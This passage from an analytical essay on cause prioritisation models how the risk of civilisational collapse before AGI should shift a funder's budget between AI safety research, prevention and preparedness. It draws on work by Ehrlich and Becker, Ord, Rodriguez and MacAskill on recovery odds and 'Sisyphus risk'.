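A funder who becomes more worried about collapse can therefore respond by moving money within research, from a theoretical programme that needs three decades to safety tests that developers could use on their next model.

She has to avoid discounting for the same wait twice. If a piece of research is useful only when AGI arrives, the factor 1 − *c* already covers the whole period until then, and finishing the work early doesn't shorten that wait. Slow projects do lose more value, because a project that takes 30 years can help only if AGI takes longer than that, and a later arrival leaves more time for a collapse. With constant rates of collapse and AGI arrival, the chance of collapse multiplies a project's value by (1 − *c*)·exp(−*hT*), where *T* is the time the project takes. If the median arrival is 24 years away and *h* is 1% a year,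 a five-year project loses 29% of its value and a thirty-year project loses 45%.

The possibility that AGI arrives before the research is ready is usually a stronger reason to prefer quick research than the possibility of collapse. With the same 24-year median, AGI has a 13% chance of arriving before the five-year project is ready and a 58% chance of arriving before the thirty-year one is, even if collapse is impossible. Ord considers a similar case in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book has a good chance of doing so in time. A 1% annual risk of collapse would reduce the remaining value by only about a twentieth.

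### Prevention as a third use

Prevention doesn't fit neatly into a two-way split, because it changes *c*. The standard terms for comparing it with preparedness come from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972). They called measures that lower the probability of a loss self-protection, and measures that lower its size self-insurance. A stronger lock is self-protection against burglary, while keeping copies of important papers at a friend's house is self-insurance. For a collapse, prevention is self-protection and preparedness is self-insurance. Ordinary insurance would not help, because no insurers would remain to pay claims.

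The risk of a permanent collapse is the chance of collapse multiplied by the chance of no recovery afterwards, so halving either one halves the risk. The same is true of the barriers in the "defence in depth" analysis by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. But halving the chance of collapse also reduces expected deaths and makes it more likely that research already under way gets used, so if both options take the same resources, prevention is the better use of them.

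An example with invented units shows how the three uses interact. Suppose *c* is 5%, a collapse would destroy 80 units of good despite existing preparedness, and research is worth 10 units if civilisation survives. Cutting *c* by one percentage point makes losing both the 80 units and the research less likely, so it is worth 1% of 90, or 0.9 units. More preparedness that brought the loss down from 80 to 60 would be worth 5% of 20, or 1 unit. If prevention had already lowered *c* to 2%, the same preparedness would be worth only 0.4 units. If preparedness had already brought the loss down to 60, cutting *c* by a point would be worth only 0.7 units.

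Prevention and preparedness are therefore substitutes, in that more of one reduces the value of the other. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, prove a similar result for people protecting themselves against illness. They also show that some spending on self-protection or self-insurance is always worthwhile, but this depends on assuming that the first dollar spent on each has an almost unlimited effect, which isn't true of a half-built refuge. Prevention and research, by contrast, make each other more valuable, so even a funder who cares almost exclusively about AI safety has a reason to want fewer wars. If research in the example were worth 40 units instead of 10, cutting *c* by one percentage point would be worth 1.2 units instead of 0.9.

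People who dislike risk have another reason to favour preparedness. Food stores make the worst outcome less bad, while a better early-warning system only makes it less likely. Ehrlich and Yin show that when a risk-averse person divides money well between self-protection and self-insurance, the last dollar spent on self-protection must cut the probability of a loss by a larger percentage than the last dollar spent on self-insurance cuts its size. It would be unwise to base a policy on this result alone. *The prevention puzzle* (Bleichrodt, 2022) reviewed fifty years of work on Ehrlich and Becker's model and found that economists still struggle to get clear predictions from it, partly because risk aversion has complicated effects on prevention.

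A government or foundation can also go wrong by letting separate teams handle the two. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies Ehrlich and Becker's ideas to whole countries and begins with an island that floods every other year. Six-foot dikes reduce this to one year in six, and fifteen-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The island can also stockpile food, and dikes reduce how much it must set aside in each dry year to have a pound in the flood year. Without dikes it must set aside a pound, with the six-foot dikes a fifth of a pound, and with the fifteen-foot dikes a tenth.

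If one agency stockpiles so well that people live as comfortably in a flood year as in a dry one, the agency in charge of dikes sees no reason to build any, because it overlooks the food that dikes would save. In Ihori and McGuire's model, a country whose agencies don't coordinate builds no dikes when stockpiling has a fair and constant price. They conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to insurance and too little to lowering risks. The no-dikes result depends on stockpiles that fully make up for the flood, and no stockpile could fully make up for a collapse. Private donors on nuclear risk also seem to favour prevention. The advice to plan stockpiling and prevention together still holds.

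Preparedness could make a collapse more likely. Founders Pledge reports the worry that civil defence would make a nuclear war seem survivable and make leaders less careful to avoid one. In the example with invented units, reducing the loss from 80 to 60 gains 1 unit, but a rise in the chance of collapse from 5% to about 6.4% would cancel that gain. A visible national shelter programme might have this effect, but a few printed manuals seem unlikely to.

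### Work that helps in more than one case

The equation assumes that research is worthless after a collapse, but some of it might survive, be found and help a rebuilt civilisation. If research kept 30% of its value on average after a collapse, an invented and perhaps generous figure, the ideal share for preparedness at a *c* of 5% would fall only from 5% to 4.9%. An archive that raised the preserved fraction from zero to 30% would do as much expected good as improving the whole research field's results by 1.6%, and it might cost far less. Research and preparedness partly complement each other, since an archive is worth more when there is more good research to put in it.

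Other projects help whether or not civilisation collapses. If *c* is 5%, a benefit in normal times counts 19 times as much as an equal benefit after a collapse. A crop programme that does 1 unit of good in normal times and 10 after a collapse would then be worth 1.45 units in expectation, while a bunker that does nothing in normal times and 20 units of good after a collapse would be worth 1. A low estimate of *c* is therefore a reason to look for preparedness projects that are also useful in normal times.

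Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point to broader measures, such as better international institutions, that strengthen several defences together. These institutions help because even a regional war that never threatens humanity can weaken the cooperation needed to contain a pandemic. Measures can also interfere with each other. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow both the disease and research on a treatment.

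The equation also treats resources as interchangeable, which is roughly true of money but not of people. A safety researcher might do as much good in a year as $200,000 of research grants, but if she moved into food security, she might do only as much as $60,000 of preparedness grants. She should then move only if a dollar of preparedness does more than about 3.3 times as much good as a dollar of research. Even then, it may be better to hire an agricultural engineer, who has a comparative advantage in that work, and keep her in research. A field can therefore shift money between research and preparedness much faster than it should shift people.

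Funders can specialise too. Ihori and McGuire find that when two countries share the benefits of protection and insurance, incentives push them towards specialising. If each country provides one of the two, both do better than they would alone. If one country provides both, it gains nothing from the partnership while the other free-rides. A foundation that knows AI and one that knows food systems could openly agree to the first arrangement, as long as each trusts the other to keep paying.

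### When to act

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that work on a distant threat is often worth more if people do it later, because of a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

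Other kinds of work are worth more if done early, such as changing a movement's direction or learning skills that people will use for years. Work that attracts more workers can grow exponentially, and Ord thought one early hour of it could well produce a hundred later ones. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though he was least certain how much this mattered. He therefore recommended building up people, money and influence over the following decade and leaving most of the specialised research for later.

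That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers. The Metaculus forecast is now 2032, so much of the period his argument treated as "later" has already arrived, and the case for postponing specialised safety research is far weaker.

A risk of collapse also weakens the case for saving. Ord's example of growth is money invested for two or three decades until it buys twice as much labour. With a 1% annual risk of collapse over 25 years, the expected gain falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.6, because a collapse would wipe out the fund along with the economy it was invested in. At 0.2%, the factor is still 1.9. Money and political influence are flexible in almost every future, but they would be useless after a collapse if nobody honoured them.

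Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to delay preparedness, because the weapons that could cause a collapse already exist and preparations have to be in place before the event. Preparations might be delayed by five years because the funder is waiting for better evidence or the builders are slow. At a hazard rate of 0.2%, that delay misses about 14% of the cases in which collapse comes before AGI if the median arrival of AGI is 24 years away, and 44% if it is six years away. An early arrival of AGI therefore favours preparations that are ready within months, such as a rationing plan, over a refuge that takes years to build. The plan also has to remain usable, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping instructions for a power failure on computers.

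By 2026 Ord was stressing how little anyone knows about when transformative AI will arrive. In the Forethought essay he gives a median of 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on it. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

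The late end of Ord's range matters a great deal to a funder worried about collapse. If AI were certain to arrive in 2038, a hazard rate of 0.2% would give a *c* of about 2.4%. If it took a century, *c* would be about 18%. His one-in-ten chance of waiting at least that long therefore contributes at least 1.8 percentage points to *c*, counting every collapse before the technology arrives. Part of the value of preparedness comes from the chance that transformative AI will be late, so a funder who plans only for the median year will put too little into it.

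## Would civilisation recover from a collapse without special preparation?

Preparedness mainly saves lives and time if survivors are almost certain to rebuild anyway, but otherwise it may decide whether humanity has a long-term future. Suppose *c* is 5% and preparedness could halve *u*, the probability that humanity never recovers from a collapse. The risk of a permanent collapse would then fall by 0.5 percentage points if *u* starts at 20%, but by only 0.025 points if it starts at 1%.

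Few people have studied the question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for it, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone. She wrote one analysis of whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation, and another of whether it would cause lasting technological stagnation. She drafted the second in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that it was outdated and that parts were probably substantially wrong. She also said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely.

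### Surviving the first years

The analysis of extinction considers three catastrophes of increasing severity.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Other damage | Survivors at first | People who could then survive without modern systems | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions, possibly more | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
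| 99.99% | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, the food and goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for several months to a year. Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over these supplies until the population has fallen to hundreds of millions or fewer. The supplies might then last up to a decade. Hunger and violence after the collapse could therefore kill almost as many people as the catastrophe itself. Those still alive would have some years to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

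Learning to live off the land can be very hard. Well-equipped European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people thrived. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks that more than 50 million of them would very likely still have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves after a collapse. She also found that a popular survival handbook contains almost all the facts that would have saved the explorers.

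Nuclear winter would make farming much harder, but not equally everywhere. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. She expects the cooling to last ten years at most and farming to remain possible in some regions, especially Australia and New Zealand. Several experts, including ALLFED director David Denkenberger, told her that even a fairly extreme loss of sunlight would leave enough people to repopulate.

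Lasting conflict is harder to assess. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but the people they studied could expect outside help. Rodriguez thinks fighting would subside once there was enough food for all the survivors, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. This is plausible, though people have often fought over things other than food. She spent only an hour or two on conflict in each of the first two cases, so her confident wording is based on little research.

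### Keeping a viable population

Even 800,000 people could be too few if they lived in tiny bands that never met. Rodriguez calculated that if survivors were spread evenly over the land, a band of ten would on average have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Roads, rivers and ruined cities would draw people together sooner. Groups might avoid each other for fear of disease, but she doubts that thousands of them would all do so for a generation. A small founding population can also grow very large. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

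Having many separate groups also protects humanity against local disasters. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that this figure is too low if the groups share dangers. A 2% chance of a pathogen or climate that kills every group would make the risk of extinction at least 2%, however many groups there were.

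She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A catastrophe could leave that few people, but most of the events that make up *c* would leave far more.

### Farming again

Farming seems the easiest major step to repeat, because people in several parts of the world invented it separately after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops and livestock, which early farmers had to breed from wild species. If a community lost its crops, it might find suitable seeds in one of the world's many seed vaults. Ash and manure supply potassium and nitrogen, and crushed bones supply phosphorus, though only on a small scale. Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker using good tools and crop rotation could support five other people.

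However, the early farmers all had a fairly stable and temperate climate, which is the leading explanation for why farming began in so many places at around the same time. Rodriguez revised her view mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for them. Survivors couldn't wait for the warming to pass, as they could with a nuclear winter, because temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

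Luke Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that warming can push past a threshold, after which the change sustains itself. The assessment found that six were highly likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, leading to changes such as the die-off of tropical coral reefs and the long-term loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. These changes would do great damage but would not make farming impossible worldwide. They do make it less safe to assume that a future society would have the same climate as the first farmers, especially if a collapse came after much more warming.

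Readers of Rodriguez's analysis suggested other ways farming could fail to support a civilisation. If a disease destroyed the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize, survivors would lose the staple crops of every early agricultural civilisation except the Andean one. A persistent human disease might also keep people from living close enough together to form cities. Either would be a much greater obstacle than not knowing how to farm.

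### A second industrial revolution

Nobody knows how much luck the first industrial revolution took, because it happened only once. Some historians think Rome and Song-dynasty China came close. Between 960 and 1127 Song China had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Other historians think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Because the industrial revolution spread so quickly, we can infer little from the absence of a second independent one about how rare the conditions for industrialisation are.

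Rodriguez estimates the average wait from the start of farming to industry using two guesses about how typical Britain's timing was. If Britain industrialised about when one would expect, the average is 10,000 years. If it was lucky, and only one history in ten would have industrialised so soon, the average is 90,000 years.

She then estimates the speed of recovery relative to the original process, using a multiplier for each difference between the two. The multipliers are 0.5 to 1.5 for the remaining resources and machines together, 1.1 to 2 for surviving knowledge, 1.1 to 3 for a healthier and faster-growing population, 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values, and 0.9 to 1 for hostility to technology. Multiplied together, these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Her best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000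 years.

She calls her largest multiplier, for institutions and values, very speculative. She reasons that religions and political traditions have lasted for centuries, and that medieval people would have advanced much faster if they had used the scientific method. But survivors could stop running experiments even if they kept their religion. Without this multiplier, her range is about 0.5 to 9, so recovery could take longer than the original process.

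Rodriguez turns these waiting times into a probability by asking whether recovery or natural extinction would come first. Ord and two colleagues had estimated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. Her results match the formula used earlier for *c*. If recovery and natural extinction occur at constant rates, with average waits of *R* and *N* years, the chance that extinction comes first is *R* / (*R* + *N*). The first two rows below reproduce her less optimistic figures, and the last two apply the same formula assuming less help from the old civilisation.

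| Was Britain lucky? | Speed compared with the first time | Average wait | Chance that natural extinction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 times as fast | 3,300 years | 0.4% |
| Yes | 3 times as fast | 30,000 years | 3% |
| Yes | The same | 90,000 years | 9% |
| Yes | About half as fast | 165,000 years | 16% |

Even a wait of several thousand years adds little risk. The risks in the table may be too high, since the natural rate is probably below 1 in 870,000, but a small population in a damaged climate could be more vulnerable than its distant ancestors. More importantly, the formula assumes that people who avoid extinction will eventually recover, so it leaves out lasting obstacles such as extreme heat. Rodriguez's overall estimate of a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery depends on the same assumption, which she later doubted because of the climate.

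Other people expect a much faster recovery. One reader of Rodriguez's analysis thought that survivors could reach the level of ancient Athens within a century and industrialise in about another. Unlike the original inventors, survivors would already know that machines such as aeroplanes were possible, and they would have wrecks and diagrams to study. Rodriguez also chose a pessimistic starting point, in which people lose farming as well as industry and live by hunting and gathering. Even so, survivors would have to grow enough food to free some people to study the wrecks, and making precise parts takes practical skill that a diagram doesn't supply.

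### MacAskill's estimate and the missing coal

MacAskill also argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even very severe catastrophes are unlikely to derail civilisation permanently. He has put the chance of eventually returning to today's technology at well over 95%, even if 99.9% of people died, leaving 8 million. That would make *u* less than 5% after an event far deadlier than most collapses.

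A Happier World, a video channel, summarised his argument for the case where 99% of people die. The 80 million survivors would match the world's population in about 2500 BC, but they would have buildings, tools and machines to use and take apart. They would also have humanity's accumulated knowledge, and some of them would probably be engineers or chemists. Enough of them would know how to farm to help feed the rest. The main exception is coal, because the survivors would struggle to industrialise if it became hard to reach.

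In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives a 95% or higher chance of recovery with current natural resources, but less than 90% if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Depletion therefore at least doubles his estimate of *u*. In 2022 he said the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of was Dartnell's essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), which concludes that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult.

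Britain could start industrialising with coal close to the surface, and later industries had oil that flowed from shallow wells. People have since burned much of the easiest fuel. What remains often needs deep mines, offshore platforms or fracking, which depend on the industry that survivors would be trying to rebuild.

The world still has surface coal, however. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is an open pit, so people could dig there without particularly advanced technology. Digging at that scale would still take large machines, and survivors in Europe or Africa would need a way to move the coal. A few big deposits are therefore good evidence that some society could industrialise, but weaker evidence that most could.

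How long accessible coal lasts depends on what people do now. The steel and cement industries use coal to reach very high temperatures, and the parts of these industries that are hardest to decarbonise produce about 9% of emissions, according to MacAskill's endnotes. Hydrogen could eventually replace coal there, but he is unsure how far that technology will advance. People might therefore keep mining coal even if they stop using it to generate electricity.

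Scrap metal would reduce the need for fuel, because survivors could melt steel from abandoned cities instead of smelting ore. They could also reuse parts that are very hard to make, such as a precision screw, which a workshop can use to cut more screws. The first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. But unprotected iron rusts, and each round of recycling loses some metal, so scrap is most useful to a society that starts rebuilding within a few centuries.

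Charcoal burns hotter than coal and comes from trees, which could spread over abandoned farmland. It can be used to make steel, but producing it takes a lot of land and labour, and people would also want wood for houses and heating. Wind and water can supply electricity with fairly simple equipment. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts. Researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, enough to support roughly one person at the average European standard of living, which takes about 40,000. Hydroelectric dams can generate far more where there are suitable rivers. Solar panels would be useful while they lasted, but making new ones requires advanced industry.

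Knowledge lets survivors use all of these resources more efficiently. Most of the easily mined volcanic sulphur is gone, for example, but a chemist can get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral. Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many basic textbooks should therefore survive even without purpose-built archives. These books would help much less with tacit knowledge, such as the skill of an experienced surgeon or steelmaker.

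These substitutes make a complete block on recovery unlikely, but they don't guarantee rapid growth. Expensive energy could keep output growing more slowly than the population, leaving most people close to subsistence with little time to invent anything. Rodriguez considers a related trap, in which farmers who barely feed themselves won't risk a harvest on a new method. She expects surviving knowledge to help people escape it, but acknowledges that she may be underestimating the danger.

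Later recoveries could be harder. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but she is much less confident that there are enough to rebuild after many collapses. A collapse would also be evidence that civilisation is fragile. In an example from MacAskill's endnotes, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of collapse is 1% a century and a 10% chance that it is 40%, which gives an overall risk of about 5%. After one collapse, that person should put the risk of another, in the century after recovery, at about 33%. MacAskill adds that a more realistic spread of initial beliefs would give a smaller change.

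### What past collapses show

Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the Hittite state and the palace societies of Mycenaean Greece fell, while Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. The Greeks lost their script, Linear B, and left almost no writing for roughly four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean. Literacy can therefore disappear from a whole region for many generations, but the Greeks didn't have to reinvent writing, because their neighbours still had it.

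The western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century. According to A Happier World, the city of Rome once held more than a million people and did not pass that peak again until the 1930s. Builders also largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez finds this troubling because it shows that people can look at a technology for centuries without working out how to reproduce it. She also describes islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were trapped on their island for generations. Survivors of a modern collapse would have far more books than either group.

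Learning continued outside western Europe after Rome fell. MacAskill's endnotes cite the political scientist Ahmet Kuru, who found that between the eighth and twelfth centuries the biggest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while those in western Europe held fewer than a thousand. Europeans could later learn from Muslim scholars, but in a worldwide collapse survivors would have no untouched society to copy from or trade with.

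Hiroshima and the Black Death are even weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the bomb, but it could draw on the rest of Japan and the world economy. The Black Death killed a quarter to a half of Europeans, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but governments, farms and trade survived. These cases show that people can rebuild after terrible losses when most of the systems around them still work. A Happier World notes that no past collapse killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

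An essay on the history website Brewminate argues that lessons from agrarian empires apply today because all societies are complex systems of people and technology. China and Egypt recovered or changed after their collapses, while the collapse on Easter Island was permanent. These cases may be good evidence that societies often fail, but they are weaker evidence about recovery, because modern societies depend on each other much more. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, summarises the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's point that interdependent complex societies now cover the planet.

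Edward Gibbon's influential history blamed Rome's fall on the loss of civic virtue, but researchers now reject this explanation as too simplistic, according to *mapping out collapse research*. If people can't agree on why Rome fell, they should be careful about using Rome to predict how a different civilisation would recover.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that past collapses often left ordinary people better off, because they escaped rulers who taxed and exploited them and could return to farming or foraging. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse because most people now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, and states have nuclear weapons. His argument suggests that the first years after a modern collapse would be more dangerous than they were for a Roman peasant, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible centuries later.

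### A range for *u*

In a comment on A Happier World's script, Haydn Belfield, who has written on collapse and recovery, called unrecoverable collapse unlikely but said we can't rule it out. A funder needs a number and can estimate one by averaging over several possible worlds, here with illustrative weights. Suppose there is an 85% chance that conditions match the first row of the recovery table, where the risk is 0.4%, and a 10% chance that they match the last row, where it is 16%. In the remaining 5%, survivors face a lasting obstacle such as extreme warming, with even odds that they never overcome it. The average is about 4.4%. Adding half a percentage point for the chance that survivors die out in the first generation gives roughly 5%.

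Doubling the weights on the two bad cases raises *u* to about 9%, and halving them lowers it to about 3%. A reasonable range for *u*, if the collapse happens in the next few decades, is therefore about 2% to 15%, with 5% as a working figure. The upper end allows for people using up the accessible coal before the collapse, which would raise MacAskill's estimate above 10%. For the foundation with $10 million, whose *c* is 5%, a *u* of 5% puts the chance of a permanent collapse before AGI at 1 in 400.

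The answer depends most on the probability of a lasting obstacle to recovery. Each percentage point added to that probability raises *u* by about half a point, while adding a thousand years to the recovery time raises it by only about a tenth of a point. Research on whether farming could survive extreme warming would therefore improve the estimate more than a better forecast of how long reindustrialisation takes.

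The chance of recovery also depends on how severe the collapse is. Dartnell, in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), describes the aim as failing "gracefully", so that society doesn't regress too far before it starts to recover. If a worldwide blackout left most machines intact and billions of people alive, *u* might be well under 1%. After a nuclear war combined with an engineered pandemic, it could be above 15%. A funder should weight these cases by their likelihood, and the milder ones probably make up most of *c*.

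## What would a collapse cost the long-term future if civilisation recovered?

If *u* is about 5%, survivors eventually rebuild after 19 collapses out of 20. Those 19 would be terrible for the people who live through them, and they may also matter to the long-term future. In "Rerunning the Time of Perils", MacAskill argues that a rebuilt civilisation might fail on its second attempt to get through the time of perils, the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself lastingly safe.

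### Sisyphus risk

MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever. He imagines a world that survives the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but then suffers a catastrophe that sets its technology back at least 100 years. Later generations would have to solve AI safety again.

Let *p* be the probability of an existential catastrophe during one passage through the time of perils, and *q* the probability that a setback follows a successful passage. Suppose for now that only one setback can happen, that survivors always rebuild, and that the rerun is exactly as dangerous as the original. Humanity can fail on the first passage, with probability *p*. It can also get through (1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail in the rerun (*p*). The total risk is

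*p* + (1 − *p*)·*q*·*p*.

If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the total is 10.9%, so the possibility of a setback adds 0.9 percentage points.

Setbacks could also keep happening. Let *E* be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. A setback puts humanity back at the start, where it faces *E* once more, so *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)·*q*·*E*. Solving for *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)·*q*).

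At 10% each, *E* is just under 11%, hardly more than with a single setback. If *q* were 50%, it would be about 18%.

A funder can use this formula to compare making the first passage safer with preventing later setbacks. A small cut in *q* lowers *E* by *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) times as much as an equal cut in *p*. With both at 10%, the ratio is 0.09/0.9, or one-tenth, so the cut in *p* lowers *E* ten times as much. This is because *p* applies on every passage, while *q* matters only by creating extra passages.

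One reader of the essay noted that percentage points can mislead here, because a programme may be more likely to cut a risk by a given fraction than by a given number of points. Suppose *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, and a funder could cut either by a tenth of its value. Cutting *p* to 9% lowers *E* by 1.7 points, and cutting *q* to 45% lowers it by nearly as much, 1.4 points.

Sisyphus risk changes the ranking of some dangers more than the total risk. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after AGI arrives, followed by a rerun with a 10% existential risk. This would add 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, five times Ord's figure.

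It is doubtful that *q* is as high as 10%, because superintelligent AI might be very good at preventing wars and pandemics. MacAskill replies that several rival powers could control such systems for decades without trusting each other, and that AI could make biological weapons easier to build before anyone had made the world safe against them. Another reader objected that a disease can't infect robots, that robots don't need farms, and that a few surviving AI systems could hold the practical expertise of almost every profession. That seems a strong reason to lower *q* for pandemics, but a weaker one for a war that destroys power stations and data centres.

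MacAskill published the essay as a draft and said he had relied heavily on AI to write it, going from the basic idea to the text in about a day. The algebra is correct, but the draft has at least one error. A reader pointed out that it defines the first passage as lasting until humanity is robustly safe, then counts setbacks from the arrival of AGI, which could be much earlier. MacAskill agreed, and said that shifting concepts like this were one of the things he found most annoying in AI writing. The error affects *q*, because a setback is far more likely in the years just after AGI than in a world that is already safe.

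### When the collapse comes first

The foundation with $10 million is worried about a collapse before AGI, so MacAskill's formulas don't apply to it directly. He considers a setback that happens after humanity has survived the dangerous transition and undoes that success. A collapse before the transition interrupts an attempt that might have failed anyway.

Without a collapse, the existential risk is *p*. After one, humanity fails to recover with probability *u*. If it does recover, with probability 1 − *u*, it faces a rerun whose risk is *p₂*. The extra existential risk from the collapse is therefore

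*u* + (1 − *u*)·*p₂* − *p*.

The table shows this in percentage points when *p* is 10%. The three values of *u* are the working figure and the two ends of the range estimated above. The values of *p* and *p₂* are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance of no recovery (*u*) | Rerun risk of 5% | Rerun risk of 10% | Rerun risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.1 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| 5% | −0.25 | 4.5 | 14 |
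| 15% | 9.3 | 13.5 | 22 |

If a rebuilt civilisation would face the same risk as ours does now, the formula reduces to *u*(1 − *p*), and all of the extra risk comes from the chance that people never rebuild. With *u* at 5%, the extra risk is 4.5 percentage points. It rises to 14 points if the rebuilt civilisation would face twice the risk ours does, and falls to about zero if it would face half.

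Extinction would reduce humanity's chance of getting through by 90 points, from 90% to zero. A collapse that reduces it by 4.5 points is therefore one-twentieth as bad for the long-term future as extinction, and one that reduces it by 14 points is about a sixth as bad. For the foundation, whose *c* is 5%, the risk of a collapse before AGI adds about 0.2 points to existential risk in the first case and 0.7 points in the second.

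So *p₂* matters at least as much as *u*, and people have studied it even less.

### Would the rerun be more dangerous?

MacAskill thinks a society that recovered from collapse would probably handle AI worse than today's. He believes today's society is on track to handle it unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, while the later society would be drawn more or less at random. In an example he gives, the risk from AI is 5% without a collapse and 20% after a recovery. His judgement that today's society is doing unusually well is mostly intuition, because we have no other civilisations to compare it with.

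He also argues, more concretely, that the rebuilt society might have worse governments and fewer resources, and might inherit dangerous technologies without the habits and institutions that had kept them in check. It might also have lost most of today's safety research, though how much would survive is a separate problem. The effect on *p₂* depends on whether less safety knowledge survives than knowledge of how to build AI. One reader of his draft guessed that the most important ideas behind AI systems would fit in a small book. If that book survived and the safety research didn't, people could reach AGI sooner and less prepared. But they might also need capable systems to study before they could do useful safety research, so the book could help with safety too.

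Another reader expected people rebuilding civilisation to search hard for the old one's records, since knowing which technologies had paid off would make investors rich. They might therefore invest in AI much earlier than people did the first time. The reader thought this could be bad, because AI progress is already frighteningly fast, or good, because faster growth creates more wealth and gives people less reason to fight over it.

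The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that catastrophes also make conflict more likely. If grudges from a nuclear war outlasted the collapse, or rebuilding produced new rivals, the recovered civilisation could enter a more reckless race than the present one. But recovery might take centuries, and the grudges could have faded by then.

However, the survivors would know that a technological civilisation can destroy itself, so they might build more cautious institutions. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a forum post on repeated collapses, allows for this effect and notes that it could even give the first rebuilt societies better prospects than the present one.

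People often fail to learn from disasters. MacAskill doubts that the 1918 influenza pandemic prepared anyone for COVID-19. A reader replied that the world developed vaccines very quickly, probably because it had experience of earlier pandemics. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean, and that the usual result is confusion. A commenter on that post quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "like half of the United States" had turned against vaccines after COVID-19. His estimate is loose, but the backlash is a fair example of a disaster making some people less willing to protect themselves.

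The warning effect has a more basic problem when the collapse comes before AGI. Survivors of a nuclear war would have good reason to fear nuclear weapons, and survivors of an engineered plague to fear biotechnology, but neither group would have seen AI go wrong. They might become more careful with powerful technology in general, though that lesson is less direct.

### Could a setback improve the odds?

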